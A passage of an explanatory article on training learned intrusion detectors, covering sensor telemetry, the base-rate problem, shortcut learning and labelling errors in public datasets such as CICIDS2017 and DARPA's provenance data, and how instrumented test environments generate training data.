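# Training AI-enabled cyber defences: sensor data, instrumented test environments and adaptive attackers

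## What learned cyber defences observe and decide

Learned cyber defences are programs that detect intrusions into computer networks, sort alerts or act against an intruder, using decision rules learned from data. Their builders fit a model to records of past activity instead of stating in advance what an attack looks like, as engineers do when they write conventional detection rules. These records, which sensors produce about a network or a computer, are called telemetry. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that examines telemetry and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. In larger organisations, these alerts usually go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts who decide which ones to investigate.

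Learned cyber defences predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Axelsson wrote in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that intrusion detection was about 20 years old and that the early systems for spotting unusual behaviour all learned for themselves what was normal. Yet at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Alex Kantchelian of Google said that the intrusion detectors then in use generally ran on rules. Many SOCs still rely heavily on hand-written rules, according to *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025).

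### The records that one intrusion leaves

Suppose an employee opens an attachment in a phishing email. The attachment starts a program on the employee's laptop that contacts a machine the attacker controls. Through that connection, the attacker steals a password, logs on to a file server and sends several gigabytes of documents to an outside address. Real intrusions take much the same route. CISA (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, described a test in which its red team (staff who attack an organisation to assess its security) used targeted phishing emails to get into two workstations and a third machine. The team then moved to a misconfigured server and used it to take over the domain controller, which checks logins for a whole Windows network.

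A packet sensor copies the units of data that pass one point in the network. At the company's internet gateway, it would capture the arriving email, the program's calls to the attacker's machine and the departing documents. Encryption hides most of the contents but leaves addresses, sizes and timing visible. The sensor would miss the step from laptop to file server if that traffic never crossed the gateway.

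Connection summaries are far more compact, with one line per connection giving the two addresses, the ports, the start time, the duration and the number of bytes sent each way. They make it easy to spot a server that suddenly sends out several gigabytes at night, but the upload can look the same whether it goes to a thief or a backup service. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, traced one break-in through the network alerts of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 03:42 one morning in November 2021, the attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database, and by 03:44 was downloading files onto it. Almost all the alerts concern what happened afterwards, when the attacker used the server to scan 250 outside machines and make 1,069 login attempts against web services. An intruder who did less of this would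 have triggered far fewer alerts. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period covered by the study's alert data could not have been found from network alerts at all.

Authentication logs fill part of that gap. They record which account tried to log on to which machine, when, and whether it succeeded. In the example, they would show the employee's account opening a session on the file server. Because the password was correct, the entry has the same form as one from any other working day, and only its context (an unfamiliar server, an odd hour) is suspicious. CISA's red team moved between sites this way, using forged credentials.

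The best record of activity on the laptop itself comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software installed on it. For each program that starts, EDR logs the program that launched it, its command line, and the files and connections it opens. These logs can show a word processor launching a command interpreter that then launches an unknown program, a sequence that suggests an attack. But EDR covers only the machines that run it, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA faulted an infrastructure operator for relying too heavily on EDR and neglecting protection at the network layer.

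Provenance graphs link such events by cause. *PIDSMaker* (2026), a paper on building detectors that use these graphs, defines one as a directed graph G = (V, E). The nodes V are processes, files and network sockets. The edges E are interactions between them, such as a process reading a file, and each is marked with the type of system call and a timestamp. For the laptop, the graph would run from the mail program to the saved attachment, then to the process that opened it, and then to the new program and its outside connection. Events that look harmless individually become suspicious when linked in a chain. However, a graph in production use can reach millions of nodes and edges, and one built from a single machine's logs covers only that machine.

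No single log captures the whole intrusion. CISA (2024) reported another red-team test in which the organisation understood the full extent of the compromise only after analysing host, internal network, outbound traffic and authentication logs together.

### Hand-written signatures and learned rules

A signature is a written description of something undesirable. In Suricata, a widely used network IDS, a rule names a protocol and a direction of traffic, then a string, byte sequence or pattern to look for in a given part of the message. It can also require an earlier match in the same connection or limit how often the alert fires. A rule for the example might list the exact address that the attacker's program contacts. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired, but it stops working as soon as the attacker switches to another server. A broader rule, say for any program that calls out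 at regular intervals, would still work after the change of address but would also flag software updaters. Teuwen and Zambon measured this trade-off on 290,000 rule revisions at a commercial SOC. Rules that matched a generalised characteristic created significantly more unnecessary work for analysts, while rules tied to specific indicators, such as known bad addresses, contributed most to detecting real incidents.

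**Supervised classifiers** replace the written description with labelled examples. Each example is a row of numbers, such as a connection's duration, port and byte counts, with a label of malicious or harmless. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then scores each new connection or file, and a score that crosses a threshold triggers an alert. The results depend heavily on the labels. At the 2019 workshop, Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike warned that data collected through an existing set of rules can produce a model that only reproduces those rules. Yang and colleagues note that real alert data also contain many failed attacks and many correct alarms with innocent explanations, neither of which fits a simple division into malicious and harmless.

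**Anomaly detectors** train on ordinary activity and need no examples of attacks. They usually learn to make predictions about that activity and treat a bad prediction as a sign of trouble. A model for log sequences, for example, can learn to predict the next entry from the ones before it. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) contrasts sequence models, including DeepLog and LogBERT, with detectors that use the causal links in a provenance graph. Among the graph detectors, Kairos encodes how the graph changes over time and gives each event an anomaly score, while Flash predicts each node's type from its surroundings.

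Detectors that look for unusual activity are attractive because a new kind of attack can still look unusual, but most unusual activity is innocent. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five graph detectors on data from company machines. When users' habits kept changing and no attack was under way, three of the five wrongly flagged over 23% of activity. By contrast, *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that early rule-based graph detectors raised few false alarms in specific settings because they kept strictly to expert knowledge, but this also made them weak at detecting unknown attacks.

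**Language models that triage alerts** take the text of an alert from another detector, often with related log entries, and produce a verdict, a priority or a written explanation for the analyst. Most of the training happens long before this, when the model learns to predict words in a very large body of general text and its developer then tunes it on answers that people wrote or rated. An organisation can add its own analysts' past decisions, but the model may also be used without any examples from that organisation's network. An intrusion that raises no alert never reaches the model, so it misses whatever the other detectors miss. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) cautions that generative systems come with no clear guarantees about their behaviour, and that even experts cannot always predict or explain what these systems do.

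**Response agents** choose an action, such as isolating a laptop, restoring a server, blocking an address, or waiting, based on the current state of the network as far as telemetry reveals it. They are often trained with rewards. The agent plays many rounds against an attacker in a model of a network, loses points for each machine the attacker holds and each service its own actions interrupt, and gradually shifts towards moves that score well. A language model can also serve as a response agent.

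Errors do more harm here than in detection. Isolating the laptop in the example inconveniences one employee, whereas isolating the file server might stop the company's work for a day. The 2026 National Academies publication says more generally that defensive actions need care to avoid unintended consequences, and that a mistake can spread through an automated workflow. Human response times give a benchmark for speed. In 2026 CISA published results from simultaneous red-team tests at two organisations. At one of them, a water utility, three employees clicked malicious links, and SOC staff isolated their workstations after about 10, two and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*.

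### Why rare attacks make for bad alerts

The detection rate is the share of malicious events that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags wrongly. Precision is the share of alerts that point to something malicious, and it affects analysts most directly because they spend their day on alerts. Axelsson argues that a detector can have a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate but still have very low precision, because attacks are rare.

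Take a network with 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them malicious, and a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags about 10 malicious events (9.9 on average). It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which makes 1,000 false alerts. Precision is 9.9 divided by 1,009.9, or about 1%. This is Bayes' theorem at work. With I for a malicious event and A for an alert:

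P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / ( P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I) )

Here P(I) is 0.00001, so the term for harmless events makes up nearly all of the denominator. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alert every ten days. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100,000.

Axelsson considered a small installation with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. With perfect detection, precision was 66% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and about 2% at 1 in 1,000. From research on operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before its precision falls to 2%, and may do so when it is wrong half the time.

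The weakness of the argument is its choice of what to count. Axelsson acknowledged that the probabilities were guesses and that the proper unit of analysis was unsettled. If all ten malicious events in the example belong to one intrusion, the defender needs to catch only one of them. A detection rate of 50% per event would then miss the whole intrusion about once in a thousand times, provided the errors were independent. That assumption is optimistic, since several steps of an attack may fool the detector for the same reason. Still, a defender can often set a stricter threshold, which detects fewer of the malicious events but produces far fewer false alerts. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

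Current detectors vary widely in how many attacks they catch and how many false alarms they raise. In one test by Xiao and colleagues, a Windows machine's graph had 44 malicious nodes and about 23,600 harmless ones. Kairos flagged 42 of the 44, but also 2,821 harmless nodes, a precision of about 1.5%. Orthrus, another graph detector, flagged only about three harmless nodes but found just one of the 44. Yet Orthrus scored better on the area under the curve, a popular measure that summarises performance over all possible thresholds, even though an analyst has to work with one.

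Alerts far outnumber incidents in working SOCs. Yang and colleagues examined 115 million alerts from an Illinois SOC over four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day for a team of nine, and could associate 0.01% of them with successful attacks. Teuwen and Zambon compared about 30 million alerts with 42 incidents. These ratios do not measure precision in Axelsson's sense, because one incident can set off many alerts and most of the surplus does not come from detectors misreading events. At least 27% of the Illinois alerts were genuine attacks that failed. Another 49% were what practitioners call benign triggers, where the detector matched what it was meant to match but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. A better model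 of traffic would not by itself remove these alerts, because the detector lacks information about the organisation and its business.

At the other organisation in the 2026 tests, a government services body, endpoint software raised alerts about the red team, but the defenders did not respond effectively. eWeek reports that CISA attributed this partly to alert noise and partly to poor contact between the SOC and the people who ran the systems.

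### An attacker who reacts

The examples so far have varied the detector but kept the attacks fixed. An adaptive attacker changes behaviour in response to what is known or learned about the defence. The attacker may have a full copy of the detector or only a guess at how such products usually work. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the red team at the government services body modified BloodHound, an open-source program that maps accounts and permissions in a Windows network, to evade the endpoint software's signatures. It later read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed. Attackers can adapt to learned detectors too. The thief in the example could spread the upload over several weeks so that no single night looks unusual. In 2000, Axelsson listed a slower method, in which the attacker teaches an anomaly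 detector that the illegitimate activity is ordinary.

Let x be a recorded attack and V(x) the set of variants, including x, that would still achieve the attacker's purpose. An ordinary test measures the share of recorded attacks that the detector flags. Against an adaptive attacker, the relevant measure is the share for which the detector flags every variant in V(x) that the attacker can find and is willing to try. This share can never be higher than the ordinary detection rate, and the ordinary rate doesn't show how much lower it will be. In network traffic, V(x) may be large. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) observes that attackers have considerable flexibility in reshaping what they send, although the properties of a connection depend on one another and the attack must still work. Each change also takes effort, and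 each trial run may raise an alert. According to the 2026 National Academies publication, automation is likely to reduce this effort and risk, with attack agents that alter their tactics at machine speed.

A learned defence must be trained on data that represents the ordinary activity and the attacks of the network where it will run, and it must keep performing well against an opponent who reacts to it. Good data alone cannot ensure the second requirement is met, because even a perfect record of past attacks contains only what attackers chose to do against the defences in place at the time.

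## Why success on public data sets misleads

Few researchers can train a detector on the records of a working company, so most use public data sets that combine staged attacks with ordinary-looking activity. The published scores are often nearly perfect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists many papers with results above 99% on CICIDS2017, a widely used set of connection summaries. Yet intrusions remain frequent, and organisations often discover them only after weeks or months. Much of this discrepancy comes from flaws in the data sets and in how researchers test on them.

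### Why real attack data are scarce

A full packet capture from an office contains private emails and passwords. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) explains that public collections of real traffic leave out message contents for this reason. This makes them useless for detectors that read those contents. Telemetry also reveals how an organisation has arranged its defences, so organisations have reason to keep it secret even when privacy is not at stake. At the 2019 National Academies workshop, Una-May O'Reilly of MIT called secure and private data sharing a fundamental problem for machine-learning researchers in this field.

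Successful attacks are also rare, as the Illinois alert records showed. At the workshop, Jay Stokes of Microsoft Research described a system for spotting intruders who move from machine to machine. Its test data included one real targeted attack, so the detection rate for such attacks could only be 0% or 100%.

Even a recorded attack is of little use without ground truth, a reliable record of which events were malicious, and producing that record is slow. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes labelling data from exercises sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers had documented their own attacks, which nobody does for an intrusion on a live network, but the researchers still had to check the documents against the logs by hand to find the few dozen processes, files and connections involved.

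Large security companies have better access to data because their products run on customers' machines and send telemetry back. Stokes said that Microsoft had been building systems to analyse such data since 2006. Outsiders usually cannot repeat experiments on it, which is why Mahoney and Chan complained in 2003 that much of the evidence on intrusion detection rested on proprietary data. Academic researchers have therefore relied mostly on a few public data sets, and a fault in one affects every paper that uses it.

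### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in product recommendation and character recognition but was so little used in working intrusion detection systems. Writing mainly about anomaly detectors, they argued that intrusion detection differs from those tasks in ways researchers had underestimated. They did not think machine learning was the wrong tool.

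Sommer and Paxson's premise is that learning algorithms work best when new cases resemble their training examples. A character recogniser trains on many samples of every letter and only has to decide which letter a new mark most resembles. An anomaly detector trains only on harmless examples and has to decide that something does not belong. That is safe only if the training data cover everything harmless, which is the "closed world" of their title. Supervised classifiers partly avoid this problem because they also train on examples of attacks. Stokes reported that Microsoft had worked with deep learning for malware classification since 2012 and that the resulting systems had advanced beyond signatures. This success fits Sommer and Paxson's premise, because a company like Microsoft receives great numbers of malicious files, many of them variants of known families, so the task is close to character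 recognition.

Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other applications of machine learning. A customer can quickly dismiss a poor book recommendation, but a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may be very damaging. The rarity of attacks makes this worse, as Axelsson's arithmetic shows.

Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what an anomaly detector reports and what its operator needs to know. For example, a detector may report that an upload is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it breaks the rules, which vary between organisations. Participants at the 2019 workshop disagreed about how much this matters. Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech said that analysts cannot relate the workings of a neural network to their knowledge of their own network. Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain replied that people turn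 to machine learning precisely where nobody knows how to write the rules, and that human explanations are often intuitive and wrong. Papernot's reply is a fair defence of a detector with a proven record, but it is less help to an analyst who has to judge a single alert without knowing what triggered it.

Another premise is that ordinary traffic may have no stable "normal" to learn, because even within one network the mix of applications and the length and volume of connections vary widely from hour to hour. The company data examined by Xiao and colleagues support this, since false alarms were high where users' habits kept changing.

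Sommer and Paxson argued that sound evaluation is unusually hard, partly because there are almost no good public data sets. They therefore asked researchers to explain why a detector works, as well as report how often it does. Almost a decade later, when Alex Kantchelian observed that deployed intrusion detectors still used rules, Lee answered that industry was about ten years behind academic research. That explanation assumes that the academic results would hold up outside the laboratory.

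### How a model learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that separates attacks from harmless activity in one data set but has no necessary connection with attacks. One example is a packet's time to live (TTL), a counter that the sender sets and each router lowers by one so that lost packets are eventually discarded. Suppose a laboratory generates harmless traffic on one machine and attacks on another that is one router further away. Harmless packets arrive with a TTL of 254 and attack packets with 253, so a model can learn to separate them by TTL alone.

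A decision tree, a model made of a series of yes-or-no questions, trains on these packets. The algorithm looks for the question that best separates the two classes, and "is the TTL below 254?" separates them perfectly. Training stops there because no errors remain. The test packets come from the same laboratory and differ in the same way, so the tree scores 100%. On another network, packets arrive from many different distances, so the question no longer separates attacks from harmless traffic. More generally, if the values of a feature s for attacks never overlap with its values for harmless events in a set of recordings, a rule based on s alone has zero error on any training and test sets taken from those recordings, and the score does not show whether the rule works elsewhere.

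The best-known early intrusion data came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which produced them for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes a test bed that imitated a small government site, with more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. KDD Cup 99, a machine-learning contest whose data set researchers still cite widely, was based on the 1998 network data. John McHugh published a long critique in 2000. According to Mahoney and Chan's summary, he objected that the laboratory had given no statistical evidence that its synthetic background traffic resembled the Air Force traffic it was modelled on. He also objected that nobody had checked how many false alarms the synthetic traffic would cause compared with real traffic, and that it lacked the malformed packets found on real networks.

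McHugh raised these questions without measuring the effects. Mahoney and Chan measured them after noticing that one of their own detectors caught many attacks because the hostile packets had a TTL one lower than the background traffic. They attributed the difference to Lincoln Laboratory generating the two kinds of traffic on different physical machines, even where both carried the same address. They then built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that value had never occurred in the training data. Set to the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top systems in the official 1999 evaluation detected between 40% and 55%, so it would have ranked among them. Many of the attacks it caught were on public web and mail servers,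 where a new sender address is not evidence of an attack. Set to the TTL byte, it detected 24 attacks with four false alarms.

Mahoney and Chan found the reason by comparing the synthetic background with traffic from their university department's server. The synthetic traffic contained 29 outside addresses and nine TTL values, while the real traffic contained 24,924 addresses and 177 TTL values. They then mixed the real traffic into the DARPA data and left the attacks unchanged. The address detector now found none of the 177 attacks, and the TTL detector found five with 43 false alarms. More serious detectors also performed worse. At 100 false alarms, their rule-learning system LERAD detected 30 attacks instead of 87, although the share of detections with a plausible explanation rose from 56% to 83%.

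The real traffic came from one server and contained some attacks, which may have slightly reduced the number of detections. But only the background traffic had changed, so the cause is unusually clear. The experiment does not discredit the whole DARPA collection. Mahoney and Chan thought the logs from individual machines might be unaffected, because real operating systems produced them.

Newer data sets show signs of similar problems. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites work in which decision trees routinely relied on port numbers and subnets, which are specific to the test network. It also notes that the creators of some benchmarks assigned labels by the attacker's address and the time of recording. A model given either clue can recover the labelling rule. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor of CICIDS2017, Campos found that classifiers did fairly well at recognising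 cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page. They did so even though the text of the web request reveals such an attack, and connection summaries contain no text. Campos suspects that the models had learned timing or size patterns left by the attack tool, but the study did not test this.

Inspecting a trained model can expose a shortcut that is not apparent from its score. In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), Arthur Jacobs and colleagues presented Trustee, a program that imitates a trained model with a decision tree small enough for a person to read. They applied it to several published models for network traffic. One classifier, meant to recognise traffic from virtual private networks, relied on details of how the recordings had been made. Others depended on coincidental correlations or failed on traffic that differed slightly from their training data. However,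 a small tree only approximates a large model and may leave out part of what the model does.

### The errors in CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded the CICIDS2017 data set over five days on a laboratory network, with simulated users and scheduled attacks. A program called CICFlowMeter then turned the packets into about 2.8 million connection summaries with 78 features each. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) compared these summaries with the original packets.

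They found that CICFlowMeter often cut connections in the wrong place. Two computers normally close a connection by each sending a packet marked FIN, but the program ended its summary at the first of these. The last few packets then became a separate "connection". Fragments of attack connections kept the attack label, although they looked like the end of any harmless connection. Other records were labelled as attacks although the attack had delivered nothing to its target. The corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records, and classifiers performed significantly better on the result. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to the 2018 set. They reported further errors at every stage, from how the experimenters ran the attacks to the documentation, and released corrected versions of both sets.

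Papers reached 99% on the flawed data despite its wrong labels, partly because of how researchers usually divide it. They shuffle all the records and set aside, say, 30% for testing. A password-guessing attack makes thousands of almost identical connections, so shuffling puts near-copies in both the training and test portions. The classifier can then memorise even a mislabelled fragment in training and be marked correct for giving its near-copy in the test the same wrong label.

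Campos measured the effect by training on all but one attack campaign and testing on the one left out. Where the data did not identify campaigns, Campos grouped it by day of recording instead. The results below use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Both models combine many decision trees. For the campaign tests, the table gives the best result among four tree depths.

| Data and test | Model | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
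|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, shuffled | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CICIDS2017, campaign held out | Random forest | 0.813 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| CICIDS2017, campaign held out | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| Corrected version, campaign held out | Random forest | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Corrected version, campaign held out | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |

On the original data, the random forest went from catching nearly every attack record to missing more than 60% of them. Leakage between the training and test portions probably explains much of this drop, but not all of it. Holding out campaigns reduced leakage, but it also made the test harder because some of those campaigns used attack tools that were missing from the training data. Campos also changed the model settings and the balance of the training data.

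The models' recovery on the corrected version suggests that bad labels had been keeping them from learning patterns that carry over to another campaign. But the corrected version kept only successful attacks, which removed some of the most ambiguous records along with the wrong labels. Records of password guessing against web pages, for example, fell from 1,507 to 73. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an easier task. The final score is also not good enough for a busy network. Campos's figures imply a false-positive rate of a few tenths of a percent, so a network with a million harmless connections a day would get several thousand false alerts daily.

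Testing a model on a recording left out of training can still be an easy test. UNSW-NB15, another common data set, has four recordings that each contain all nine types of attack, so the one left out probably resembles the others closely. Random forests tested this way still had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on each class) of 99.3% when they only had to separate attacks from harmless traffic, but 38.2% when they had to name the type of attack.

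Leakage of this kind is one of many recurring mistakes. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent what the detector will meet in use, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, where the developer uses information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. The papers covered malware and other security problems as well as intrusion detection, so these mistakes are not limited to network data.

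### From one network to another

A direct way to expose a shortcut is to train a model on one network and test it on another. Campos did this with CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which have the same features and many of the same attack tools but come from different network layouts. This is a mild test of transfer, or how well performance in one environment carries over to another.

When trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, the random forest detected 68% of attack records with 90% precision. XGBoost detected only 24%, although it had been the better model when both training and testing used the 2017 data. When trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, the random forest detected 40% with 54% precision, and XGBoost detected 30% with 26% precision. An earlier study that Campos cites tested four anomaly detectors on the same pair of data sets, and their performance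 also dropped.

The random forest reached 90% precision only because more than half of the 2018 records, as Campos prepared them, are attacks. Its balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless connections. At that rate, a network with a million harmless connections a day would get about 110,000 false alerts. XGBoost wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of harmless connections but missed three quarters of the attacks, so neither model would be much use to an analyst.

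A detector may also fail on its own network when the attack is new. In *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026) tested classifiers on attacks that were absent from the training data, using two methods in two settings, and examined the effect of the number of features. They describe near-perfect accuracy as an illusion that loses value when unseen attacks arrive, and they propose seven evaluation criteria. A shuffled test cannot support the common argument that learned detectors will catch what signatures miss, because every attack in the test closely resembles attacks in the training data.

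### Provenance graphs repeat the pattern

Detectors based on provenance graphs use richer records than connection summaries. DARPA supported this work too, with staged intrusions on machines that logged activity in detail. Recent papers again report near-perfect detection. But Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading systems in one framework and concluded that the systems were not fit for practical deployment.

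One reason is that earlier papers often counted harmless activity as malicious. A common scheme labelled every node within two steps of a known attack node as malicious. If a malicious program reads a system file that hundreds of harmless programs also read, all of those programs are labelled malicious too. A detector that flags them all is credited with hundreds of correct detections but gives an analyst hundreds of useless leads. Other schemes labelled everything that descended from a compromised process, or scored a whole batch of events at once. Bilot and Pasquier checked the data manually and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per data set, where earlier work had labelled thousands. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) adds that precision calculated by giving credit for nodes near an attack may not describe the alarms that a detector actually raised.

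Bilot and Pasquier list further faults. Some systems learned their numerical representation of file names and commands partly from the test data. Researchers tuned their own system carefully but not the systems they compared it with. Results also changed sharply when the same system ran again with identical settings, and *PIDSMaker* notes that most studies report only one run.

Elaborate graph-based models may be unnecessary. Bilot and colleagues built a small neural network, called Velox, that ignores the wider graph. For each event, it converts the text attached to the two things involved (a file path, command line or network address) into numbers and predicts the type of system call that connects them. It treats events it predicts poorly as suspicious. Velox matched or beat the graph-based systems on five of seven DARPA data sets. The comparison used a measure that rewards finding at least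 one node of each attack with few false alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how much of an attack a detector can reconstruct.

The same group designed Velox, chose the measure and drew up the labels, so its result alone would call for caution. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an even cruder method. They listed every program name and path that occurred in training and flagged any process that was not on the list. On four DARPA data sets, this method matched or exceeded the learned detectors on key measures of the alerts.

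Graph models may add little, but the evidence suggests that at least part of the reason they show no clear advantage is that these data sets are too easy. On Theia, the data set with the fullest and most varied descriptions of each process, Guerra and colleagues' own graph model was clearly better than the other learned systems at ranking and recovering malicious processes. On the other three it had no clear advantage. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) examined how easy the data were by measuring how much background activity recurred at predictable intervals and how many attack steps looked unlike anything in training. For every detector they tested, synthetic background activity inflated the share of harmless activity correctly passed, and conspicuous attacks inflated the share of malicious activity caught.

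A list of known programs works well when the simulated users never install anything, but staff in a real company add and update software all the time. Xiao and colleagues similarly complain that the victims' activities in the DARPA exercises were simple.

### What better labels can repair

Researchers can fix some of these faults by reprocessing existing recordings. They can rejoin connections that a program cut in two, separate failed attacks from successful ones, and apply the label "malicious" only to the nodes that took part in the attack. They can also remove addresses and other features that reveal the label, and keep each campaign entirely in either the training or the test data. All this requires the original packets or logs. Campos had to leave out one family of standardised data sets because its creators had merged all the connections into a single file without preserving the time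 boundaries.

Some labels still cannot be recovered. Guerra and colleagues point out that the labels for the DARPA graphs can show that a process took part in an attack without showing when it became malicious. The same process may have done harmless work for days beforehand.

Relabelling a data set cannot add behaviour that nobody recorded. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024), Robert Flood and colleagues catalogued design faults that recur across public data sets. Some concern labels, but others are in the traffic itself, such as attacks with too little variety or single features that almost determine the class. The corrected CICIDS2017 still contains only 18 records of cross-site scripting and 13 of database injection, each from a single campaign, and Campos's models still performed poorly on both. With only one campaign of each type, a researcher cannot train a model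 on one campaign and test it on another.

Mahoney and Chan's remedy was to mix real background traffic with the existing staged attacks. This removed the address and TTL artefacts without requiring the attacks to be staged again. But the mixture contained real traffic to only one server, so some attacks still stood out by their destination. Privacy concerns also prevented the release of the real traffic, so anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment had to record traffic on their own network.

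## How instrumented test environments produce training data

Researchers who need reliable labels and want to publish their data usually have to stage the activity themselves. They build a network for the experiment, install sensors, run ordinary work and attacks on it, and record which events belonged to the attacks. Engineers call such an instrumented test environment a cyber range when it consists of real or virtual machines and people can also hold exercises on it. Most of these environments emulate a network by running real operating systems and software on virtual machines, so they produce genuine logs. A simulation, which is often used to train response agents, only computes an abstract model of a network.

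The largest public collection of system logs from such an environment is DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*. It dates from September 2019 and grew out of Transparent Computing, a DARPA programme that had tested very detailed logging on a few machines. DARPA wanted to know whether the technology would still detect intrusions on a network of 1,000 machines. It released the data, a by-product of that test, with a warning that they were "practically guaranteed to be imperfect".

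### Machines and simulated users

A test environment starts from a network plan and a set of machine images. For OpTC, each physical server ran 50 virtual Windows 10 clients. The team later halved the total to 500 clients because the smaller network was easier to start and manage. Copying images is easy, but the copies share their software and settings, and they are often the same number of network hops from the sensor. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023) found this problem in traffic they recorded on a university campus. Nearly all the machines that generated harmless traffic had the same time-to-live (TTL) value, because the campus network has a flat layout, and the models learned to treat other values as attacks. Mahoney and Chan had already found that TTL values separated attacks from harmless traffic in DARPA's 1999 data.

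Exercises tend to have more varied networks. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE), a US Department of Defense platform. Each of four defending teams had about 200 virtual machines, mostly Windows 7 and Windows 10 workstations, with about a dozen servers, network devices and emulated industrial controllers. The organisers left a few vulnerabilities in every team's network to give the attackers a starting point. The intrusions therefore began with flaws the organisers chose, which may not be the ones a real intruder would find.

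Programs then simulate the staff. OpTC's simulated users edited documents and presentations, exchanged emails with attachments and browsed websites. Researchers use this harmless activity to count false alarms, but its main weakness is that it leaves out things real staff do. Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021), in *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection*, found that shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) made up a visible share of the malicious events and were practically absent from the harmless ones. A detector trained on OpTC can therefore learn to treat any shell command as an attack without lowering its score on OpTC, even though administrators in a real company run such commands all the time. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025), in *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, add that the release has no documentation of the harmless activity,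 so outsiders have to work out from the logs what the simulated users did.

### Scripted and human attackers

An experimenter can script the attacks or hire people to carry them out. MITRE's Caldera, for example, automatically runs a chosen series of attack techniques across a network. Atomic Red Team is a library of small tests, each reproducing one technique from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, followed Atomic Red Team's steps on Windows and Linux machines to record 20 attacks. They noted the time of each step and did nothing else on the machine during the attack. This gives very clean labels, but the recordings contain no ordinary user activity from which the attack must be distinguished.

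Scripts that use a single attack tool also leave that tool's patterns in the data. Beltiukov and colleagues trained four models to recognise password guessing against a web server, using attacks generated by a tool called Patator. When the same kind of attack came from another tool, Hydra, the models' average F1 was only 0.84. Retraining them on a mixture of the two raised it to 0.93.

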